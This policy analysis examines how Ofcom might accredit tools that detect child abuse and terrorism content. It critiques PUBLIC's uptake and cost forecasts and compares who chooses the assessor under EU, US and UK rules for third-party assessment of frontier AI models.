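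A single score may not be enough to identify the best tool. For example, NIST also tests software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. In the latest results, reported by Singal (2026) in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, the best algorithm depended on the age groups that matter most, people's demographics, the image resolution and the age threshold. A website that needs to keep out 12-year-olds might therefore want a different product from one that checks for adults.

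NIST publishes detailed error rates for face recognition systems, usually without setting a pass mark. Developers volunteer to have these results published, even though economists have observed that optional labels tend to show only that a product passed. However, new entrants to the one-to-many test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

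The number of entrants in NIST's tests is evidence against Ofcom's argument that independent testing would deter developers. Testing may be less work for developers than an audit, because they mainly have to supply software that runs on NIST's system, not evidence on sixteen Objectives. But NIST's tests are free, and a good result can win a developer customers around the world. Ofcom would have to pay for the testing to make it free for developers, and it may be unable to offer them the same commercial benefit.

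### How far the comparison can go

These schemes differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of any one feature. TRUSTe and NIST both ran voluntary schemes with very different results, but their applicants also differed (websites and face recognition developers), and NIST doesn't need fees from the companies it tests. None of the schemes changed from voluntary to mandatory while researchers were studying it. The record therefore gives better evidence about who should pick the assessor than about whether developers should have to apply.

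The consequences of failing an assessment vary widely between schemes. A New York driver whose car keeps failing its emissions inspection can get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs. A medical device maker without a certificate cannot sell its device anywhere in the EU, so it has much more to gain from deceiving its assessor. A vendor that fails Ofcom's assessment can still sell its tool, which should make fraud less tempting than it was for PIP.

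Assessors also face different penalties for their mistakes. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its seal. In the PIP case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. Regardless of who chooses the assessor, it will probably be more careful if it expects to pay damages for wrongly granting certification.

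Outsiders can only catch misreporting when they have a second source of information. Edelman had SiteAdvisor's data, and surgeons could see that PIP's implants had ruptured. Other schemes may look honest because nobody has checked them. Missed abuse images are especially hard to count, so a detection tool could perform badly for years without causing a scandal like PIP's.

Ofcom commissioned a survey of other schemes before designing this one. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023) reviewed 11 schemes, in fields from aircraft maintenance to sustainable buildings, in a seven-week project based on desk research. PUBLIC advised Ofcom to reduce the burden on applicants to encourage participation, but noted that high assurance often requires technical testing. It also warned that some findings from other sectors might not apply to detection technology.

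One of the schemes it studied could provide a closer comparison. Cyber Essentials, a British cybersecurity certificate, has a basic version, in which an assessor reviews an organisation's answers about itself, and a "Plus" version, which adds a technical audit. Researchers could compare how often organisations with each version suffer security breaches, but careful organisations may be more likely to choose Plus. It would be better to offer free technical audits to a random sample of basic applicants and see how many of their answers are wrong.

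## What developers, platforms and charities told Ofcom

There is no record of applications to study, so the most direct evidence about who would apply for accreditation is what developers have said. PUBLIC, the consultancy that studied the scheme's feasibility for Ofcom, interviewed some developers between April and August 2025. Others had already responded to Ofcom's consultation, as had platforms, charities and public bodies.

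Many respondents had something to gain or lose. Google makes detection tools, offers some of them to other companies and runs platforms that could receive a Technology Notice. The Internet Watch Foundation supplies platforms with hashes of known abuse images, and its members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ofcom also withheld some respondents' names. Three unnamed respondents said in-house tools are the most effective, and readers can't tell whether they were platforms defending their own software.

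### How many developers might apply

PUBLIC held 24 interviews, but only 11 were with technology companies likely to apply or with their industry associations. The others were mostly with bodies that might help run the scheme. It also did desk research and received seven survey responses, but the survey asked about the costs of running such schemes and went to organisations that might help run this one.

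The potential applicants told PUBLIC that whether they applied would depend on commercial benefits, such as more credibility, better market access and an advantage in winning contracts. These would have to justify the time and money spent on applying.

PUBLIC forecast roughly 40 to 80 applicants in each application period, with periods two years apart. It started with the world's safety technology companies and estimated that 49.0% make relevant kinds of tool, 53.2% are large enough to cope with an application, and 53.8% deal with CSEA or terrorism content. It multiplied these shares together and arrived at 106 possible applicants. Working backwards, the total number of companies must have been about 756:

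$$756 \times 0.490 \times 0.532 \times 0.538 \approx 106$$

Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated, but a company that makes tools for removing illegal content is probably more likely than average to deal with CSEA or terrorism. If every company with a relevant kind of tool dealt with one of them, the pool would be 197 companies. But PUBLIC also counted companies that check users' ages, and Ofcom had not decided whether their tools were eligible. The pool also appears to leave out platforms that might submit in-house tools, because the figures come from reports on safety technology companies.

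The estimate of how many companies would apply is weaker still. PUBLIC reported that 63% of the companies it interviewed would apply without conditions, 26% would apply under certain conditions and 9% were not interested. It then cut both the first figure and the sum of the first two by a fifth, because companies that like the idea may be more likely to agree to an interview. This gave a range of 51% to 73%. The same cut applied to 7 and 10 companies out of 11 gives the same range, so the worldwide forecast seems to be based on 11 interviews. Even if PUBLIC had chosen the 11 companies at random, 7 of them being willing to apply without conditions would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 31% and 89%.

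The arithmetic is also inconsistent. Applying 51% and 73% to 106 companies gives 54 and 77 applicants, but PUBLIC's table for the first period shows 42 and 61. PUBLIC doesn't explain the difference. Reducing 54 and 77 by a fifth would give about 43 and 62, so PUBLIC may have applied its one-fifth reduction twice. The published range of 40 to 80 covers both sets of figures.

For later periods, PUBLIC assumed that only 10% of applicants would pass and that 80% of those who failed would try again. With 42 applicants, about 38 would fail and 30 would return. But PUBLIC based the 10% partly on one of Ofcom's proposals for setting pass marks in independent performance testing, which Ofcom has since dropped. If half the applicants passed, only about 17 would return. PUBLIC supported the 80% with an 89.2% re-accreditation rate in similar schemes, but that rate presumably describes organisations that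 had already passed.

The forecast that dozens of companies might apply is little more than a guess. The interviewees could say yes without committing to anything, and they could not know how much work an application would take, because Ofcom had not settled the number of questions or supporting documents. PUBLIC itself listed low uptake as a risk, especially among smaller companies that see little commercial value in an optional scheme.

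### What independent testing would cost

PUBLIC also estimated what the scheme would cost to set up and run. The ranges are wide because Ofcom had not decided who would do the work or where to store the test data.

| Version of the scheme | First year | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £146,000 to £628,000 |
| Audit and independent testing | £1.2 million to £9.3 million | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

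Other things being equal, testing would add between £1.5 million and £5 million in costs over roughly the first four years. Much of this would pay for a secure place to run the tests and for the test data, which PUBLIC priced at about £592,000 to £2.2 million. PUBLIC warned that the data estimate might be too high. It used the price of legal data because nobody can lawfully buy abuse images, and the charities and public bodies that hold them would probably charge Ofcom less.

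The Internet Watch Foundation told Ofcom that it was willing to help test tools on its own datasets. The offer would not cover terrorism content or the lawful images needed to measure false positives, and it would give the charity influence over the scheme. Still, it would ease one of the main practical problems with testing tools that detect child sexual abuse material.

PUBLIC did not estimate what either version would cost a developer, so its figures can't show whether testing would deter applicants.

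### Whether testing would put developers off

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, supported leaving out the testing stage. It feared that cost and operational difficulties would discourage developers, and that commercial sensitivities would stop platforms from submitting their tools. If few tools passed, Ofcom would have fewer to choose from when it issued notices. The charity has no tool to submit, so these fears were predictions about how other organisations would behave. It suggested building parts of the testing stage into the audit.

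Google opposed testing for most tools on practical grounds. It said a classifier tuned for videos of real people on YouTube may do badly on a gaming platform where most content is animated, so results from a single test set could be misleading. It also said that test data would go out of date as offenders changed their methods, and that American law might prevent companies from sending abuse images to Britain. Google thought testing might be feasible for hash matching, where tools are easier to compare.

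Google's concern about test data is reasonable, but it also applies to the audit. If a tool's accuracy depends so much on the platform, a developer's own results from YouTube are also weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. A common test would at least let the assessor compare the tools on the same material.

PUBLIC's interviewees were less opposed. They wanted test data that resembled real use, a chance to fix minor faults and retest, and results that accounted for whether a tool ran on a phone or a large server. They worried that testing without these would discourage developers, particularly small ones.

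The interviews also took place while Ofcom's published proposal still included testing tools, yet about seven of the 11 interviewees said they would apply and set no conditions. This is evidence against the idea that testing would keep most developers away, but it is weak because PUBLIC was studying both versions of the scheme and did not report which one each company had in mind.

### Paperwork and trade secrets

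Even without the testing stage, developers still have to prepare evidence for the audit. Cyacomb, Videntifier and the British video games trade body Ukie warned Ofcom that the costs could be hard on small firms. PUBLIC left companies with fewer than ten employees out of its forecast because it assumed they could not manage an application. By its figures, that excludes nearly half the industry.

Google objected to the gap between 5 points for comprehensive evidence and 1 point for limited evidence. A developer that narrowly misses the higher grade is treated almost like one that submits nothing, and Google thought this might discourage applications. It proposed more grades in between. Ofcom kept the gap in its advice. More grades would be fairer to developers with reasonably good evidence, but assessors would face more borderline decisions.

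Google also wanted applicants to choose which performance measures to submit. It said YouTube could not practically measure recall across the whole platform, and instead tracks how many views prohibited videos get before removal. Letting developers choose would save them money if they could reuse figures they already collect, but it would also let them leave out measures on which their tools do badly. Ofcom accepted some flexibility but required the evidence to include the false positive rate.

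Several of PUBLIC's interviewees asked for draft submissions and feedback, so that the audit would judge their tools instead of their skill at filling in forms. Small companies feared that one paperwork mistake could make a good tool fail. Feedback would help them, but it would also teach developers with poor tools how to make their submissions convincing. The assessor could limit this risk by explaining what evidence a question requires without commenting on how to improve a particular answer.

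Other developers shared Google's concern about trade secrets. PUBLIC's interviewees were open to submitting detailed evidence but wanted legal safeguards for it. Better safeguards might therefore do more than a shorter form to encourage some developers to apply.

Ofcom replied that some cost was inevitable because the Act requires accreditation. It said it had recommended standards "no more onerous than is required", and that developers could use evidence they already had, such as the figures on automated moderation that platforms must publish under European Union law. It promised to consider what support to offer applicants once the government had published the final standards.

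### A mark of quality

The two charities wanted Ofcom to make accreditation more attractive. The NSPCC suggested turning it into a respected industry standard that would help developers sell their tools. The Internet Watch Foundation proposed a certificate similar to the BSI Kitemark, a British quality mark. It also suggested a preliminary assessment for new tools, which could help their developers find investors.

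Ofcom turned down the comparison with the Kitemark, repeating that accreditation is neither approval nor endorsement.

This probably weakens the main reason to apply. The benefits that developers described to PUBLIC (credibility, market access and an advantage in procurement) all depend on customers caring about accreditation. Without such customers, a developer's main remaining incentive is the chance of business from a notice. The Internet Watch Foundation warned that if Ofcom rarely used notices, this incentive would also shrink, and the "risks of association" might outweigh the benefits. For instance, a messaging company that opposes scanning might avoid a vendor whose tool Ofcom could force on it.

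Ofcom can't completely remove the commercial value of accreditation. It has to report each year on the tools it has accredited, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool was among them. PUBLIC expected some vendors to imply a guarantee that Ofcom never gave. It recommended clear rules on how companies may describe their accreditation, so that honest vendors could get some benefit from passing without misleading customers.

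Ofcom still has good reasons not to promote a mark. A platform that saw a Kitemark would probably assume the assessor had tested the tool and set a limit on its errors. A more valuable mark would also give developers of poor tools more to gain from exaggerating their results, just as TRUSTe's seal was useful to untrustworthy websites.

The NSPCC's proposals are difficult to combine because it wanted accreditation to help developers sell their tools, but without the testing stage that would have made accreditation more trustworthy. If Ofcom later introduced testing, it could reasonably promote accreditation more strongly, and the commercial benefit might then offset some of the extra cost to developers.

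Publishing scores would be another way to reward good tools, but PUBLIC's interviewees disagreed about it. Some wanted the transparency, while others feared that customers would see the scores without their context. According to PUBLIC, Ofcom doesn't have to publish individual results or name developers that fail. This makes applying less risky for a developer's reputation but gives customers less information.

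### The danger of an oligopoly

One unnamed respondent feared that Ofcom would accredit so few tools that their owners could overcharge platforms and make switching difficult. If 42 to 61 developers applied and 10% passed, as PUBLIC assumed, only four to six tools would be accredited for all the types of content that Ofcom might want to detect. Some types might have one tool or none. More tools may pass now that Ofcom has dropped testing, but nobody has estimated how many.

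Ofcom said it had tried to reduce this risk by avoiding unduly high standards and leaving out testing. That should increase the number of accredited tools, but a platform doesn't benefit much from a wider choice if some of the extra tools are bad.

Ofcom's refusal to offer a quality mark may also limit the problem. If accreditation matters only for notices, the few accredited vendors gain an advantage only in selling to platforms that receive one. If every customer came to expect an official mark, those vendors would have an advantage throughout the market, and a small company that couldn't afford to apply might lose existing customers.

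### Who should assess the tools

Respondents agreed more about the assessor than about cost. X, Ukie, Google and the National Crime Agency all wanted any outside assessor to be independent or impartial. The National Crime Agency also called for consistency between assessors, checks on conflicts of interest and a high level of expertise. In its summary, which is not exhaustive, Ofcom mentions no respondent who asked for developers to choose their own assessor.

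PUBLIC heard that few potential assessors are both credible and independent, because many experts already work for large platforms or vendors. Google's demand that the assessor have no ties to tool makers could even exclude the Internet Watch Foundation, which works closely with them. Ofcom might have to accept some past connections, provided assessors disclose them, but bar anyone with a current financial interest in an applicant or its competitors.

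Ukie wanted Ofcom to consult stakeholders on the criteria for choosing an assessor. Consultation could increase the industry's confidence and expose an unsuitable candidate. But future applicants would help decide who judges them, so Ofcom would also need to hear from people whom the tools might wrongly flag.

Ofcom agreed that these points were relevant. PUBLIC's interviewees accepted outside assessors in principle, but slightly preferred Ofcom to take an active part because they saw it as independent and trustworthy. PUBLIC also estimated that outsourcing the work would cost between £450,000 and about £3.4 million more than doing it in-house over the same period of roughly four years.

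PUBLIC recommended that Ofcom start with a small scheme run mainly by its own staff and consider giving outside bodies more of the work once the scheme was established. Under this plan, developers could not choose their assessor at first.

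## Who chooses the assessor under rules and proposals for AI models

As Parliament and Ofcom did with detection tools, legislators must now decide whether developers of AI models have to accept an outside assessment and who picks the assessor. Most rules and proposals for AI models let developers choose the assessor, unlike PUBLIC's plan for Ofcom.

### Self-assessment and outside evaluators in the European Union

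The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make assessment compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In most cases the developer will check its own system against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration that the system meets them and keep the documents for regulators. Only some systems will need assessment by a notified body, the type of private assessor that certified PIP's breast implants. These include some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed a notified body, such as many medical devices.

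The developer of a biometric system can still assess it internally if the developer follows official European standards in full. Otherwise the developer picks a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the Act assigns the notified body's role to a public authority instead.

These duties do not apply yet. According to CEPA, a think tank, the EU has postponed some of the most demanding ones. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The standards are also unfinished. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first one designed for the Act, which covers how developers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission recognises it, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the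 matching parts of the law. Like Ofcom's audit, a check against this standard would mostly examine procedures.

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A developer can show that it follows them by signing a Code of Practice. While the EU was still drafting the Code, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued that it should require third-party assessment by default before a developer releases a model. The developer would be exempt only if it searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. Their paper, for the think tank interface, made several arguments:

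- Testers of these models have a lot of discretion over their methods, so a company that tests itself is setting and grading its own exam.
- EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of the largest online platforms.
- Car makers can demand certificates from their suppliers, but a small firm that builds on a large developer's model has to take what it is offered.
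- Assessment costs little compared with the millions or billions that the largest developers spend on training.

Soder and Oueslati also cite Enron and Wirecard as companies whose internal conflicts of interest undermined reliable checks. But both companies paid outside auditors, who approved their accounts for years, so the scandals are a better argument for taking the choice of auditor away from the company than for requiring an auditor. Soder and Oueslati would have the EU's AI Office accredit assessors and enforce standards of independence, but developers would still find their own assessors.

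The final Code, published in July 2025, came close to this proposal for models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers that sign it agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators to test such a model. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market, or if they cannot find an evaluator after a search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exemption gives a reluctant developer a reason to search badly, for example by offering a low fee or very little access. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

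### Bills and pilots in the United States

Congress has not passed a law requiring outside assessment of AI models. The White House instead has a voluntary agreement with developers, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

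Several bills would go further by using independent verification organisations (IVOs), government-licensed private assessors that compete for developers' business. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills, and AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the state schemes.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who assesses? | Status in early December 2026 |
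|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Auditors that the companies hire | Companies have until 31 December to hire them |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Yes, if they are very large | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | Not passed; one sponsor has published a revised version |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | IVOs, with official approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |
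| California's SB 813 | No | A private body accredited by the state attorney general | Failed |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Up to five IVOs approved by the state | Enacted in spring 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its lead sponsors were the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

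The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out in detail how an IVO would work. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The process has four steps:

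1. The developer gives the IVO access to its unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO must state in its report any important limit on what it could see.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has 7 days to say whether that is enough.
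4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends Commerce its response, along with the IVO's opinion.

The second step makes it hard to hide a bad verdict, and opinion-shopping is so effective elsewhere because bad verdicts can be hidden. The access rules also go well beyond those of Ofcom's audit. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to $1 million a day. The same fine applies if it misrepresents something important in its own response to Commerce, but the section on IVOs sets no separate penalty for giving an IVO false information.

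Developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to Commerce.

### What certification would be worth in court

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, so it offers no reward for doing so. An optional scheme has to give developers a reason to take part. California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from tort liability (civil claims for damages by people they harm). Connecticut's certificates will help companies in court but won't protect them completely.

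Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* reports that Fathom, the nonprofit that backed SB 813, has proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer met a heightened standard of care. A court would assume that the developer had met that standard unless the injured person proved otherwise.

A certificate that reduces damages could be worth far more to a developer than Ofcom's accreditation is to a vendor. If a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages and a certificate would reduce that by 40%, the certificate is worth $40 million. That gives the developer a strong reason to volunteer, and an equally strong reason to look for an IVO that will grant the certificate. If an IVO granted one wrongly, people harmed would also find it harder to win compensation.

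### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters of IVOs argue that governments understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. Under their model, the state chooses the outcome and private specialists work out how to test for it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". According to an argument published in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models, and the FRONTIER Act would help a profession develop outside them.

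*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, says independent verification organizations (IVOs) should examine models with their own tools and methods instead of confirming what developers say about themselves, and compares this to crash-testing a car. Ofcom's audit does not include a test of this kind.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects competition to improve quality. He says no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. This is probably true, but a developer could also want its IVO to be lenient. In his account, the only pressure for strictness comes from the government, which can revoke an IVO's licence for biased or shoddy work.

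Under the July bill, Commerce must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have reduced catastrophic risk enough. The IVO can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to record problems in writing.

How well the threat of losing a licence works depends on how often lenient verdicts are discovered. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a developer that would leave if the IVO were strict, and its licence is worth $50 million. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 10% a year. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient IVO could go undetected for a long time. Commerce can order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a minimum number.

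The market could also be very small. If six developers met the thresholds and three IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income when one left. The section on IVOs doesn't stop a developer from changing IVO after a critical report, though Commerce could write a rule that does.

Supporters of IVOs have recognised some of these problems. Fathom says participation must be compulsory where risks are catastrophic, and that a competitive market suits voluntary schemes for lesser harms better than it suits the compulsory scheme. It also reports that Anthropic's proposed framework includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors without a government licence. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest on this point.

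### Insurance instead of referees

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law and AI also published, objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money if the judgement is wrong.

If a model had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage, claims would average $10 million a year. An insurer that believed a flattering safety report and charged only $4 million would lose $6 million a year on average. An IVO that earned $4 million for writing the same report would pay none of the claims. Under the July FRONTIER Act, injured people could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and only if they could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

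Insurers may also have reason to pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so its owner gets only part of the benefit, while a company that insures the whole street gets much more of it.

Developers could still shop around under this system, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest premium. Unlike an IVO, that insurer pays for its mistake, but if disasters are rare, it may undercut more careful rivals for years first. Its losses are also limited to what it can pay. If an accident causes $100 billion in damage and the insurer can pay only $1 billion, it has little financial reason to worry about the other $99 billion.

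Insurers may not want to cover AI developers. Tech Policy Press cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If insurance were compulsory and no insurer would provide it, developers could not legally operate.

Insurers also need someone to assess how risky a model is. According to a piece in Fortune, they have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risks, so independent verification has to come first. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes a similar point about companies that use AI, whose insurers cannot see whether the claimed safety controls exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. This seriously weakens the idea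 that insurers would build an inspection system themselves.

The two approaches could work together if the insurer chose the IVO. The IVO's customer would then be a company that loses money when an assessment is too optimistic, like the investors in Mayhew and Pike's experiment. The insurer might prefer an IVO that is too strict, but a developer could respond by moving to another insurer.

### Assessment by the government itself

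The SAFE AI Act would rely on government evaluators rather than referees or insurers. The evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use or release them. Developers could not pick a lenient evaluator, and evaluators would not depend on developers for fees. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three federal bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

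Governments can put pressure on their own evaluators. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president who wanted a particular model released, or a particular company punished, might be able to influence every verdict through one centre. Ofcom would face a milder form of this risk if it assessed detection tools itself.

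### The United Kingdom's voluntary approach

Outside online safety, Britain has no general law that requires AI developers to have their systems assessed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) instead aims to improve the quality of "assurance", a broad term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The roadmap counted over 524 companies in the British assurance market, but said third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

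The government considered three ways to raise quality:

| Option | What it would check | The government's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | The skills of individual assessors | It needs training courses and agreed skills that do not yet exist |
| Process certification | A particular method, such as a bias audit | It is slow and costly, and could fix methods in place while they are still changing |
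| Accreditation in the ISO sense | The assurance firm | Few suitable standards exist, and firms' services vary widely |

It chose the first as the best option in the near term. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills assessors need, rather than creating a regulated profession immediately. For process certification, it pointed to a cybersecurity scheme that took firms an average of six months to a year to complete. Many firms had opted out because of the cost.

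The government was reasonably cautious about standards, but trained assessors can still be lenient, as Gujarat's certified pollution auditors were. A code of ethics may help, but under the roadmap a developer could still hire a different assessor or none.

The roadmap covers assessors' access to data and models in more detail. Developers may refuse to share training data or details of a model because they fear losing trade secrets, and they often don't know what an assessor needs. The consortium would list the information required for each type of assessment, and the government would later consider how to put the resulting guidelines into practice. The roadmap also mentions trials of secure computing environments in which an outsider can test a model without taking a copy. It set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

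CEPA reports that in January 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredited the British Standards Institution to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft hold such certificates, which confirm that a company has a process for managing risk but do not guarantee that its models are accurate or safe.

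### What assurance professionals say

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who had experience of auditing AI, evaluating models, writing standards or training assessors. Two research bodies, the British Ada Lovelace Institute and the American Center for Democracy and Technology, ran the study jointly. Many interviewees worked in a field that would gain customers if governments required assessments, and the sample was too small to show how common any opinion was.

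They expected demand to come mainly from regulation. As governments moved towards deregulation, some also hoped that companies would pay for assurance to win customers or protect their reputations. Groves and colleagues suggest that it could reassure investors too. These benefits are similar to the commercial ones that developers described to PUBLIC, and they depend on customers knowing what an assessment means. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. Customers who believe this have little reason to favour a company for being certified.

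Regulation can also create demand for a poor assessment. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the law specifies which measure of bias to use. One interviewee pointed out that the audit does not measure the tool's overall accuracy. Some interviewees still saw the law as a useful start, while others worried that weak standards would turn assurance into box-ticking. One auditor said a company could meet some ISO 42001 criteria by doing either "the littlest amount" of work or an enormous amount.

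Groves and colleagues describe a trade-off: outside assessors are more independent than a developer's own staff but know less about the system. Outside assessors therefore need enough information to make up for that disadvantage, so the FRONTIER Act's access rules matter as much as its licensing rules.

Several interviewees thought that clear standards would help assessors stay independent by letting them show that a finding came from an agreed method. But there was little agreement about who should write the standards, and people from several organisations suggested their own. Interviewees also wanted assessors to keep auditing separate from helping a client prepare for an audit.

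Groves and colleagues define a third-party assessor as one that has no contract with the company it assesses, for example because a government appointed it. An assessor with such a contract is a second party, though they note that the distinction often blurs in practice. By this definition, an IVO hired by a developer is a second party, as is an outside evaluator a developer appoints under the EU's Code. Ofcom's assessor would be a third party if Ofcom, not the developer, hired it.
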